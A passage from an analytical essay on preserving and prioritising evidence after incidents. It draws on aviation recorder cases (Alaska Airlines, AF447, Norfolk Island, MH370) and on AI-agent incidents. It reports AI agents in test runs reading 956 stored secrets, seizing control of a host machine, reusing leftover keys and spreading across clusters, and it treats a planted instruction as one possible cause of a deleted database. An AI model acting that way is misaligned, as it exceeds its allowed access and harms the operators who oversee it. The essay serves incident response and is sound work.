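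Under Alaska Airlines' manual, crews were supposed to pull the circuit breakers for both the voice recorder and the flight data recorder as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure, but nobody did. The NTSB found that the surviving sound began at 18:31, about an hour and twenty minutes after the blowout and more than an hour after landing. If the recorder held exactly two hours, it overwrote the blowout at about 19:11 and was still running at about 20:31. Pulling the voice recorder's breaker at any time in the first hour and a half after landing would therefore have saved the recording of the blowout. By the time maintenance staff came to pull it, the recorder had overwritten the whole flight.

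The flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as speed and altitude, kept its data despite the same oversight because it had far more storage. It was required to hold at least 25 hours of data, and investigators extracted about 68. A second device, which the airline used for its own monitoring, held nearly 32 hours, including the accident flight.

The loss of the audio mattered more for some questions than for others. The NTSB could explain the blowout from physical evidence and factory records. Scrape marks on the fittings indicated that the plug had moved upwards before it blew out, the four bolts meant to prevent that were missing, and the aircraft had left Boeing's factory with the plug wrongly installed. But no other recording could replace the audio for understanding the crew's experience. Without it, Homendy told the Associated Press (2024), investigators couldn't "fully understand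 all of the challenges the flight crew faced".

### From two hours to 25

Recordings had been overwritten in many incidents before the Alaska case. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder overwrote its recording of the approach before airline officials understood how serious the event was. In 2018, the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for new aircraft and listed 14 events since 2003 in which investigators had found the recording overwritten. By January 2024, it had counted at least 14 more.

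International and European rules already required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large new aircraft built from 2021. Congress extended the requirement to US airliners in May 2024, including those already in service. As of August 2026, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* covers airliners built since 16 May 2025 and gives older ones until 16 May 2030 to comply, so an older airliner can still lose its cockpit recording in two hours. Smaller new aircraft must comply from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on their weight.

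Longer recording is cheaper to build in than to add later. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one on a new aircraft, whereas replacing the recorder on an existing aircraft costs around $25,000 for the device alone. Pilots' unions objected because they feared that employers or prosecutors would misuse a whole day of conversation, and some commenters expected crews to speak less freely. The FAA replied that its own rules forbid it to use recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back.

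Developers of AI systems can rely on someone to suspend deletion after an incident, or they can keep records long enough that a slow response doesn't destroy evidence. Keeping records longer is safer because people often recognise an incident late, but it also means holding more private material. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied this trade-off in depth for agent logs.

### Stopping harm and keeping evidence

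Pulling a breaker on an aircraft at the gate can only help, because the aircraft is no longer in danger. An AI agent, however, may still be breaking into other systems while responders decide what to copy. They have to stop it, but the quickest ways to do so, such as killing its processes and reinstalling its machines, also destroy evidence.

OpenAI's responders faced an easy version of this problem on 5 July, when they took the compromised Artifactory server offline and preserved its storage. The server had already failed late the previous evening. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server online by 01:16, under five and a half hours later, so preserving the storage evidently didn't delay the repair for long. OpenAI doesn't mention saving the server's memory, and the outage may already have cleared much of it.

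The agents were still active when the next alert came, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying machine. Software environments and storage volumes that the agents had created were also deleted at 17:11, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't identify who or what deleted them. OpenAI doesn't blame evidence collection for the delay, but evidence can be lost, and further harm done, during a delay of this length.

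On 20 July, responders copied the agents' files from the outside account before removing them, and credentials in those copies linked the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face's records might eventually have exposed the link too, since it reported finding Artifactory's network name and the same outside account in its own investigation. But when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data, neither side made the connection. The copied files later gave OpenAI a reason to ask whether the incidents were connected.

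Responders also reimaged the machines they knew were compromised and started to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Reimaging replaces everything on a disk with a clean copy, so it removes an intruder's hidden ways back in but also destroys any evidence on the disk. OpenAI's account doesn't mention copying the disks first, though responders may have done so.

#### Containing first

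The main argument for containing first is that waiting can harm other people. In July, agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. An active intruder also threatens the evidence, because it can delete files, forge records and overwrite old traces with new activity. Even abandoned material can be dangerous, as when other agents reused leftover keys on 19 July.

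#### Capturing first

One argument for capturing evidence before a shutdown is that shutting a machine down erases its memory at once. Brezinski and Killalea warn that even disconnecting a machine may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it loses its network connection. Responders who act on the first foothold they find may also miss others, and a hurried repair may fix the wrong fault. For instance, OpenAI's fixes of early July blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators but didn't keep them off the internet. That example supports a later restart more than a later shutdown, because OpenAI had the old server's storage by then and could have studied it for longer with the tests switched off.

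The two positions are closer than they sound, because both would isolate the system early and neither requires anyone to switch it off before collecting evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal by Xiyue (2026), gives the first six hours the motto "Preserve before interpreting". Responders would secure the logs, record the model version and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs before anyone settled on an explanation. They would also pause access to the model wherever possible during those hours. Brezinski and Killalea list removing "external avenues for change" as a step before collection.

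If responders can't both contain the agent immediately and preserve the evidence, they should delay containment only when the evidence they would lose matters more than the harm they expect while they copy it. They will often have to guess at the harm, and the advice of 27 June to let the test continue shows that early guesses can be far too low. When people outside the organisation are at risk and nobody knows how far the agent has got, containment should come first.

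#### When a snapshot does both

Responders can often use a snapshot to stop an agent without losing its state. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one, they can freeze the machine from outside, block its network access and copy its memory and disk. Freezing it from outside doesn't rely on programs that the agent may have altered, and a program inside a frozen machine can't wipe anything.

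Freezing the virtual machine works only if it is done quickly and the intruder doesn't also control the host machine. Some agents did control the host on 19 July. Responders also have to save more than the virtual machine, because the model and its context often run elsewhere and an ordinary snapshot may miss the chips' memory. Freezing one machine doesn't disable stolen passwords or stop copies of the agent elsewhere, so someone must revoke credentials at the same time. The snapshot will contain those credentials, so it must be stored securely. Engineers should start repairs only after these steps, and EU law may still restrict what a provider can change before it informs the authorities.

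Few teams could improvise all this during an attack. On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring small virtual machines for all workloads in the affected research environment, which should make snapshots easier. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company, and to terminate them automatically if the staff on call don't respond to an alert. Such a tool could save the context, memory and disk of each run before ending it. If it only kills the process, it will contain the incident but delete the most perishable evidence.

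## Ranking evidence by value, cost and risk of loss

Even a team with good snapshot tools has to decide what else to save and what to examine first. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published in 2006 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends ranking sources of data by likely value, volatility and effort. Analysts estimate likely value from experience and what they know so far. Effort includes staff time, legal advice, equipment and outside experts. Data from a company's own router, for example, probably takes much less effort to get than data from an internet provider. NIST accepts that there may be too many sources to acquire them all, but its default is to preserve evidence when it's unclear whether that's needed.

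NIST lists the factors but gives no formula for combining them, so an analyst still has to choose between a valuable log that is safe for a month and a minor one that will be lost tonight. Separate rules for preservation and analysis make this choice easier, because volatility no longer matters once someone has made a safe copy.

### When to preserve

Investigators should preserve an artefact when

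probability of loss × expected later value > cost of keeping it

The probability of loss is the chance that, if nobody acts now, the artefact will be gone by the time somebody wants it. The later value is what investigators expect to gain from the artefact beyond what they could get from other surviving records, minus the cost of analysing it. The cost of keeping it includes copying, secure storage and disruption. NIST notes that managers may have to approve taking a critical system offline for six hours to copy its disks, and that equipment held for a court case may be out of use for years.

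If several artefacts qualify and only one person is free to copy them, the team should divide each artefact's expected loss per hour of delay by the hours needed to copy it, and start with the highest result. Suppose a test machine is worth $150,000 to the investigation, has a 10 per cent chance of being wiped each hour and takes two hours to copy. An outside account is worth $100,000, has a 2 per cent chance of being wiped each hour and takes ten minutes to copy. The account should go first, even though an hour's delay costs an average of $15,000 for the machine and only $2,000 for the account. Copying the account first delays the machine by ten minutes, at an expected cost of $2,500, while copying the machine first delays the account by two hours, at an expected cost of about $4,000.

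### What to examine next

For recovery and analysis, investigators should next take whatever offers the most expected value per unit of cost. They should stop when no remaining artefact, or combination of artefacts, is worth its cost. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a medical example, in which a doctor should stop testing when a further test would cost more than any result could be worth.

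Dividing by cost has a simple justification in fault-finding, the subject of *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995). Suppose a device has exactly one fault, and a technician checks its components one at a time until they find it. The order with the lowest average cost ranks each component by the probability that it is faulty divided by the cost of checking it, highest first.

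To see why, take two consecutive checks, X and Y. Doing X first saves the cost of Y if X finds the fault, so the expected saving is X's probability of finding the fault times Y's cost. Doing Y first saves Y's probability times X's cost. So X should go first if its probability divided by its cost is higher than Y's. Any sequence that breaks this order contains a consecutive pair that the technician could swap to save money. The cost of the repair doesn't affect the order, because the technician pays it regardless of when they find the fault.

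In the example of the deleted database, suppose that reading the transcript costs $5,000, examining the machine image costs $20,000 and re-running the checkpoint costs $60,000. Suppose also, for the moment, that each check shows with certainty whether one particular cause was responsible. The transcript tests for the planted instruction (probability 0.5), the re-run for the disposition from training (0.3) and the image for the fault in the scaffold or permissions (0.2). Checking the causes in order of probability would cost $39,000 on average. Ranking the checks by probability divided by cost puts the image before the re-run, although the cause it tests for is less probable, and lowers the average to $33,000.

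This ordering is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single fault, each check gives a certain answer about one component, and the cost of a check doesn't depend on earlier checks. Evidence from an AI incident rarely meets these conditions. A transcript, for example, can be misleading, and it affects the probability of every cause on the list.

### Greedy selection

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, study a rule that can handle uncertain and overlapping evidence. At each step, the investigator divides the value each remaining item is expected to add, given everything seen so far, by its cost and takes the item with the highest ratio. Computer scientists call this rule greedy because the investigator plans only one step ahead.

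Choosing each item to examine after seeing the previous result can save a lot of work. Suppose a developer has 64 successive checkpoints, knows that the last one misbehaves, and wants to find the first that does. If every checkpoint after that one also misbehaves, the developer can test one in the middle, discard half the range and repeat, which takes six tests. A developer who had to choose all the tests in advance might need 63.

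Golovin and Krause prove that the greedy rule gains at least 63 per cent of the expected value of the best possible plan with the same number of items, provided two conditions hold. The expected benefit of an extra item must never be negative, and it must never rise as the investigator sees more results. The second condition, which they call adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns. They extend the result to items with different costs. They note that their framework doesn't directly cover choices that change the thing under study, so it leaves out a live examination that overwrites part of a machine's memory.

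The guarantee is weaker for an investigator who must reach a fixed goal at the lowest cost. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) reports an error in the original proof for this case and proves a new limit on the greedy rule's average cost. If the goal is to rule out 20 wrong answers, that average is at most about 16 times that of the lowest-cost plan. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) gives a limit of about four times for items with independent results, but the results in an investigation aren't independent, because the artefacts all reflect the same underlying cause. These limits describe worst cases and don't predict how well the rule will do in a particular investigation. With only a few artefacts, it's better to work out the possible plans directly.

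### The deleted database with costs

Suppose identifying the right cause is worth $1 million to the company, perhaps because the company would otherwise fix the wrong thing and lose another database. The gains are those calculated earlier, and the costs include only examining each artefact, because keeping it is usually much cheaper.

| Artefact | Rise in chance of naming the cause | Worth | Cost | Worth per dollar |
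|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.235 | $235,000 | $5,000 | $47 |
| Machine image | 0.155 | $155,000 | $20,000 | $7.75 |
| Checkpoint re-run | 0.19 | $190,000 | $60,000 | $3.17 |

The team should read the transcript first. There is a 47.5 per cent chance that it shows a planted instruction. If it does, the probability of that cause rises to about 0.95, and the team should stop because the other two artefacts could not change the answer, even together.

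If the transcript shows no planted instruction, the most likely cause is a disposition from training, with a probability of about 0.54, followed by a fault in the scaffold or permissions, at 0.36. Examining the image would now raise the chance of naming the right cause by 0.30, and the re-run would raise it by 0.22. Examining the image costs $20,000 and is worth about $299,000, so the team should do that next. The team should then stop, because the re-run could no longer change the answer, whatever the image shows.

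Investigators who follow this plan spend $15,500 on average and identify the right cause 89 per cent of the time. Examining all three artefacts would cost $85,000 and be equally accurate. No other sequence does better, so the greedy rule finds the best plan in this case.

It does so without Golovin and Krause's guarantee, which requires that an item's benefit never rises. Here, the value of the image nearly doubled after the transcript revealed nothing useful. Such increases are likely to be common in investigations, because ruling out the favourite explanation makes evidence about the others more useful.

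### Why all three should be preserved first

The image might be lost if the team reads the transcript before deciding whether to save anything else. Before anyone reads the transcript, there is a 52.5 per cent chance that the image will be worth about $279,000 after the cost of examining it, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. The chance to examine it later is therefore worth about $146,000. An idle test machine like the one described earlier has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting a day. If the image has to come from such a machine and reading the transcript takes a day, the preservation rule justifies spending up to about $135,000 to copy the machine first, and copying will almost certainly cost far less.

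The case for keeping the checkpoint is less obvious because the plan never uses it. It is insurance against problems with the other two artefacts. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the image is unreadable, keeping the checkpoint is worth about $8,000. The checkpoint is also useful if somebody may have altered the transcript. If the chance of that is one in five, and neither the transcript nor the image shows anything suspicious, the re-run would be worth about $80,000, which is more than it costs. Averaged over all possible results, the option to re-run is worth about $7,000. The $8,000 and $7,000 are small beside the value of the image, but they probably exceed the cost of stopping a clean-up job from deleting one checkpoint.

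The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, when writing about whether to develop natural land. Development can't be undone, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, preserving it has the extra benefit of letting them use what they learn. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

Whether a team would analyse a piece of evidence today is the wrong test for whether to delete it, as a version of the database case shows. Suppose the image is already lost and the re-run costs $120,000. The re-run would add only $114,000 to what the transcript provides, so a team that had to commit to it today would refuse, and might conclude that the checkpoint is useless. But a team that keeps the checkpoint can read the transcript first and pay for the re-run only if the transcript shows no planted instruction.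 That option is worth about $51,000 on average.

The transcript has no extra value if nobody will read it or if the team would do the same thing whatever it contained. The argument also does not justify keeping everything, because the drawbacks of holding private data and live credentials can outweigh their likely value.

### Evidence that is useful only in combination

The greedy rule can fail badly when one artefact is useless without another. Suppose a team has $20,000 to spend. An agent left an encrypted archive on a disk, and the only copy of the key is in the machine's memory. The archive and the key cost $10,000 each to recover. Together they would raise the chance of naming the right cause from 0.5 to 0.9, but either one alone would add nothing. A summary report costs $5,000 to examine and would raise the chance to 0.52. The greedy rule picks the report first because it is the only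 item that adds value alone, and the remaining $15,000 is too little to recover both the archive and the key.

The greedy rule picks the report, because it is worth $4 for every dollar spent, while the archive and the key each appear to be worth nothing. The team then has $15,000 left, which isn't enough for both the archive and the key, so it finishes with a 0.52 chance of being right instead of 0.9. A bigger budget wouldn't help a team that considers only one item at a time, because after the report it would see nothing else worth buying. The stopping rule therefore has to include combinations of items.

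The same mistake does more harm in preservation. If responders assign no value to the key, they have no reason to keep the machine switched on, and the archive may then become permanently unreadable.

Golovin and Krause illustrate the problem with "treasure hunting" cases, in which the results of several items together reveal where the treasure is. They prove that, under a standard assumption about what computers can do efficiently, no fast method can guarantee a plan close to the best in such cases. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that combined effects can also cause a greedy rule to fail when it measures benefit by information gain or by the value of information.

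Choosing tests by how many explanations they eliminate can also waste effort. Suppose there are 100 equally probable causes, each with its own test, and the company needs to know only whether the cause is number 100, a fault in the model. One test settles this. But every test is equally good at eliminating causes, so a company that counts eliminations may start with number 1 and need about 50 tests on average.

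Golovin and colleagues propose a different measure. They list every pair of explanations that call for different decisions and weight each pair by the product of the two explanations' probabilities. A test removes a pair if it rules out at least one of the two explanations, and they choose the test expected to remove the most weight for its cost. This measure does have diminishing returns, so the greedy rule has a guarantee again. An investigator can use the idea without the arithmetic by asking which explanations would lead to different decisions and which artefact would distinguish between them.

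Checking every combination of artefacts soon becomes impossible. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a set of observations is intractable in general for the kind of model used in the database example, where the findings are independent once the cause is fixed. Thirty artefacts with two possible results each have more than a billion combinations of results. They form only 435 pairs, though, and most are obviously irrelevant. Engineers can usually identify the important pairs by saying what they would need to read or run each artefact. For a checkpoint, that might be the scaffold, the settings and the exact software version.

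### Quick searches and missed evidence

Digital investigators often begin with triage, a quick look at many sources to decide which to examine fully. This saves time but can miss evidence. METR and Redwood made a similar trade-off when they had AI agents read the July transcripts, accepting some errors to save time.

A full examination can miss things too. According to NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review of the field's scientific basis, there are often several ways to search for information, so two examiners may find different parts of what is relevant. The review also notes that the methods often don't go through formal peer review, and practitioners instead come to trust them by trying them and sharing the results. A team that relies on a quick search should therefore test it first on old transcripts with instructions planted in them.

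In the database example, suppose a $500 keyword search finds a planted instruction 60 per cent of the time when one caused the incident, and a full reading finds it 90 per cent of the time. Both give false alarms equally often. On its own, the search raises the chance of naming the right cause by 0.085, compared with 0.235 for the full reading. The search finds two-thirds as many planted instructions as the full reading, but raises that chance by just over a third as much.

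The search is still worth doing if the team reads the whole transcript whenever the search finds no instruction. If the search does find one, the team can skip the full reading. Assuming a full reading would find everything the search finds, this approach is as accurate as always reading in full and cuts the average cost from $5,000 to about $3,900. Stopping after an empty search saves $4,500 compared with a full reading but loses $150,000 in expected value.

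### Invented numbers

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows that the right answer is worth $1 million, or that a transcript would reveal a planted instruction nine times in ten. Multiplying these guesses produces dollar figures that look like measurements. A company could also adjust the guesses until they justified deleting an embarrassing record, and the calculation would make the decision look more neutral than it was.

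One reply is that investigators rarely need exact figures. They can sort artefacts into rough classes by asking whether an artefact could change a decision, whether it will survive until somebody needs it, and whether it would take hours or weeks to examine. This is enough for much of the database example. Reading the transcript and then, if necessary, examining the image is the best plan for any payoff above about $67,000, so the team needn't agree on $1 million. Including costs also makes the ranking more stable. The ranking by value alone changed across the five sets of priors tried earlier, but the ranking by value divided by cost is the transcript, then the image, then the re-run under all five. This is because the gains always differ by less than a factor of two, while the costs differ by a factor of three or more.

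Golovin and Krause's theoretical result only partly supports this reply. If errors in the estimates mean that the chosen item may be only half as good as the best one, the guarantee falls from 63 per cent of the best plan's value to 39 per cent. If the best item in each class is ten times as good as the worst, the guarantee is below 10 per cent. Rough classes work well in the database example because the artefacts differ greatly, but the differences may not be as large in other cases.

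Whether to pay for the re-run depends on how likely it is that somebody altered the transcript, and no investigator can reliably tell a 10 per cent chance of tampering from a 20 per cent one. Suppose the transcript and the image have both revealed nothing. If the chance is 10 per cent, the re-run is worth about $24,000, less than its $60,000 cost. If it is 20 per cent, the re-run is worth about $80,000 and the team should pay for it.

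The objection is stronger against expensive analysis than against preservation. Copying the machine image would still be worthwhile if almost any of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, and a team that spends a morning refining them may lose the image. For an expensive re-run, the team should work through a range of figures and accept that the decision may still require judgement. Writing down the estimates before anyone opens the evidence makes it harder to adjust them afterwards and lets an outsider see which guess determined the decision.

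## Aviation decisions on recovering lost evidence

Air-accident investigators often have to decide whether to pay to recover evidence that they may never find or that may add little. In the four cases below, they searched for an Air France jet's recorders for two years, left a small ambulance jet's recorders on the seabed but later went back for them, stopped searching for a Malaysian airliner and then resumed, and raised almost all of a TWA jumbo jet.

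### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It was outside radar coverage but had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes. The last position arrived at 02:10 and the last automatic maintenance message about four minutes later. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used these two messages to calculate that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of the last position. That circle covers more than 17,000 km² of ocean, much of it above steep underwater mountains.

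The BEA was mainly looking for the two flight recorders. Its *Sea Search Operations* (2012) gives the cost and result of each phase of the underwater work.

| Phase | Method | Area covered | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. June–July 2009 | Listening for the recorders' beacons | About 22,000 km² | €9 million, including phase 2 | Nothing heard |
| 2. August 2009 | Towed sonar | 1,230 km² | Included in phase 1 | Nothing found |
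| 3. April–May 2010 | Towed sonar and robot submarines | Nearly 6,300 km² | €12 million | Nothing found |
| 4. March–April 2011 | Robot submarines with sonar and cameras | About 1,250 km² | €4 million | Wreck found at 3,900 m |
| 5. April–June 2011 | Cable ship and remotely operated vehicle | Wreck site | €6 million | Both recorders raised |

The French government shared these costs with Airbus and Air France. The two companies also managed the contracts for phase 4, although both had a stake in what the recorders would show.

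By the end of 2010, the BEA had spent €21 million without finding the wreck, and it could not get that money back whatever it did next. Based on the later costs, another search would cost €4 million, and raising the recorders would cost €6 million more if the search succeeded. With an even chance of success, the expected cost was €7 million, so the search was worthwhile if the recorders were worth more than €14 million.

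### How a search map works

After phase 3 failed, the BEA asked analysts from Metron, an American company, to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains the four-step method.

1. Divide the area into cells and give each one a probability of containing the wreck, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the prior map.
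2. For each cell, estimate the detection probability, which is the chance that a given number of hours of searching would find the wreck if it were there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results. The total is the chance that the search succeeds, and the best plan is the division of the available hours that makes it highest.
4. If the search finds nothing, multiply each cell's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there. Rescale the results so that they add up to one, and use the new map to plan the next search.

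Suppose a wreck has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of lying in each of three cells, and a team searches the likeliest one without success. If its sonar had a 0.9 chance of detecting a wreck there, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36, and the team should move on. If the chance was only 0.5, they become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so the searched cell is still a serious candidate. If the sonar was broken, the probabilities don't change. A team that overrates its equipment will therefore abandon the right place too early.

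Stone and colleagues combined three estimates to make the prior map. The first spread the probability evenly over the circle and had a weight of 0.35. The second, with the same weight, was based on nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising height. All nine ended within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third came from tracing the drift of recovered bodies back to the time of the crash, and had a weight of 0.3 because nobody knew the currents well.

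The analysts then updated the map for each unsuccessful search. They gave the two sonar searches a detection probability of 0.9, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. They trusted the surface search much less. Aircraft had taken almost six days to find any debris, which seemed so unlikely that the analysts allowed a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

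### The silent beacons

The search for the beacons was the hardest to interpret. Each recorder's beacon should have sent out pulses of sound for at least 30 days after entering the water. In June 2009, ships towed underwater microphones over much of the circle, including the spot where the wreck was later found, but the microphones picked up no pulses.

Stone and colleagues estimated a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 m, and a 0.8 chance that any one beacon had survived the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail together, it was 0.72. The analysts thought the second case more likely and settled on 0.77. Because the ships heard no beacon, the analysts multiplied the probability of every place the ships had covered by 0.23.

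This figure can have a large effect. If the covered area started with 60 per cent of the probability, the silence would cut that to 26 per cent, but if both beacons were dead, the area would keep its 60 per cent. The analysts doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas.

They later wrote that it would have been better to estimate the location and state of the beacons together, because each estimate affects the other. By their figures, if the ships had passed over the wreck and heard nothing, there was about a 70 per cent chance that both beacons were not working.

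It is still uncertain why nobody heard the beacons. The BEA recovered one, which didn't produce a normal signal even when tested with a new battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash had disabled it, whereas the BEA calls the test inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the accident. A microphone had twice passed within about 2,400 m of the wreck, close enough in theory for its operator to hear a beacon. But the equipment didn't record the raw sound, so no one could check later for a faint signal.

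A French submarine recorded underwater sound from 30 June 2009, but its recordings led the search to the wrong place. In May 2010, the navy announced that it had found two possible beacon signals in them. The BEA diverted its ship to the area for six days and found nothing. Searchers later found the wreck 40 nautical miles away.

Stone and colleagues argue that failing to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. In a published *Discussion* of their paper, Welsh (2014) credits the analysts' beliefs more than the method. The earlier searches had also used assumptions and evidence, and a Bayesian team that believed the listening ships had cleared the area would have looked elsewhere.

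Welsh's argument is persuasive. The wreck was 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. The estimate based on earlier accidents gave a 28 per cent chance that it would be within that distance, while spreading the probability evenly gave less than 3 per cent. Much of the map's accuracy therefore came from knowing where similar aircraft had crashed. The BEA's final plan was also simple, starting at the centre and skipping whatever sonar had already covered. The map mainly gave the BEA a good reason to return to an area where ships had already listened.

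### What the Air France recorders added

Before the recorders were available, the BEA had the automatic messages and more than a thousand floating objects. The messages showed that the aircraft's speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The debris indicated that the aircraft had hit the water in one piece. Neither explained why the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, because the messages reported equipment faults, not what the pilots did or said.

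Jean-Paul Troadec, the BEA's director when the recorders were recovered, said that without them "the investigation could not be conclusive", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Both recorders were fully readable after 23 months on the seabed. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) explains that ice crystals blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

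This changed what needed fixing. European regulators had already told airlines in 2009, without evidence from the recorders, to replace many of the suspect sensors, but the case for training pilots to recognise and recover from a stall at high altitude depended heavily on the recorders.

The BEA also saved money by separating the search from the recovery. It sent a ship with no lifting equipment to find the wreck, and shortlisted three recovery contractors in advance so that it could hire one quickly. The search team took more than 85,000 photographs before anyone moved anything. The recovery team then raised the recorders, the engines, the onboard computers and a few other parts chosen beforehand, and left most of the aircraft where it was.

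### The Westwind off Norfolk Island

On 18 November 2009, a Westwind jet registered as VH-NGA was carrying a patient from Samoa to Australia, with a fuel stop at Norfolk Island. Low cloud prevented a landing. After four failed approaches, the crew didn't have enough fuel to reach another airport and ditched in the sea about 6 km from the island, according to the *Media statement* from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). All six people on board survived.

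The bureau knew where the wreck was, in about 48 m of water, but left the recorders there. It had a reasonable argument: recovery would be expensive and carry some risk, and investigators could question both pilots. The recorders' value lay in what they would add to the pilots' accounts, and that was surely less than in the Air France case, where nobody survived.

The first report, published in 2012, blamed the pilots, who disputed this (AIN, *Aussie TSB Reopens Westwind Crash Investigation*, 2015). An Australian Senate committee then examined the investigation, including the decision on the recorders, and recommended that the bureau retrieve them without further delay (Parliament of Australia). The bureau asked the Transportation Safety Board of Canada to review its methods, and the review (2014) compared the case with two other Australian investigations. The bureau reopened the case on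 4 December 2014, days after the transport minister had said he would urge it to consider doing so (Australian Flying).

World of Aviation reported that an underwater survey in March 2015 found the aircraft largely intact, with sand partly covering the tail section that held the recorders. The bureau hired a contractor to help raise the recorders. After about six years in the sea, they yielded just over two hours of cockpit audio and 116 hours of flight data.

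The audio recording covered the approaches and the ditching, so investigators could check the pilots' memories against it. The flight data also helped them work out how much fuel the aircraft had at each stage. But the flight lasted more than four hours, so the recording didn't include the crew's conversations before take-off, when they decided how much fuel to carry.

The second report, published in 2017, looked much more closely at the operator and the aviation regulator. Investigators got most of the new evidence from those two organisations and also carried out more than 20 interviews. None of this work required a dive. The recorders probably improved the account of the last two hours, while the documents and interviews did more to explain why the crew had been in that position. These effects are hard to separate completely because the new investigation also had a new team.

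There was still a strong case for recovering the recorders at the start. The bureau was criticising pilots who disagreed with it, and the recorders were the best evidence that neither side controlled. Leaving them behind made the report easier to attack. The inquiry, the Canadian review and the second investigation almost certainly cost more than an early recovery would have. Judging a recovery only by its chance of helping to name the right cause leaves out the value of evidence that both sides will accept.

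### When to stop looking for MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777, disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Satellite data showed that it had turned off its route and flown south, probably until it crashed in the southern Indian Ocean. Australia, Malaysia and China spent A$198 million searching 120,000 km² of seabed without finding the aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Final MH370 report outlines extraordinary search effort*.

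In July 2016, ministers from the three countries agreed to suspend the search if the aircraft wasn't found in the current area, unless credible new evidence identified a specific location, according to the ATSB, which led the underwater search. Experts reassessed the evidence that November, and studies of how debris had drifted pointed to a new area of 25,000 km². Malaysia's transport minister said that this was "not specific enough", SBS reported, and the governments suspended the search on 17 January 2017.

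The governments were asking for a level of precision that their first search never had. Under the stopping rule for examining evidence, a search instead continues as long as the next part is expected to be worth more than it costs. The first search cost an average of A$1,650 per square kilometre, so covering the new area at the same rate would have cost about A$41 million. With an even chance of success, that would have been worthwhile if finding the aircraft was worth more than A$82 million, less than half of what the governments had already spent.

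Their caution has some merit. When a search finds nothing in the area that experts favoured, it casts doubt on the experts' methods as well as on the area. A new prediction that relies partly on the same satellite data therefore deserves less confidence than it would have before the search.

The search resumed in 2018 on different financial terms, under which Malaysia would pay Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, only if it found the wreck. The company did not find it. Malaysia agreed similar terms in 2025 for a new site of 15,000 km², with a fee of US$70 million, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026). Malaysia therefore had to decide only whether the wreck was worth US$70 million, while the company could judge the odds for itself and took on the risk of finding nothing.

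The drawback is that the company also largely controls the timetable. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it searched for only 28 days, covered about 7,571 km² and found nothing. The families' group Voice370 said the ship had then left for other work. The group argued that Malaysia should readily extend the contract, since it would pay nothing for another failed search, and suggested offering similar terms to other companies.

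Finding nothing in the first half of the site is not in itself a reason to abandon the second. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that the wreck was somewhere in the 15,000 km², spread evenly, and that sonar would detect it nine times in ten when passing over it. If a search of half the site finds nothing, the chance that the wreck is anywhere in the site falls to 45 per cent, but the chance that it is in the unsearched half rises from 30 to 41 per cent. Searching that half costs the same as before and is more likely to succeed, so if it was worth searching then, it still is.

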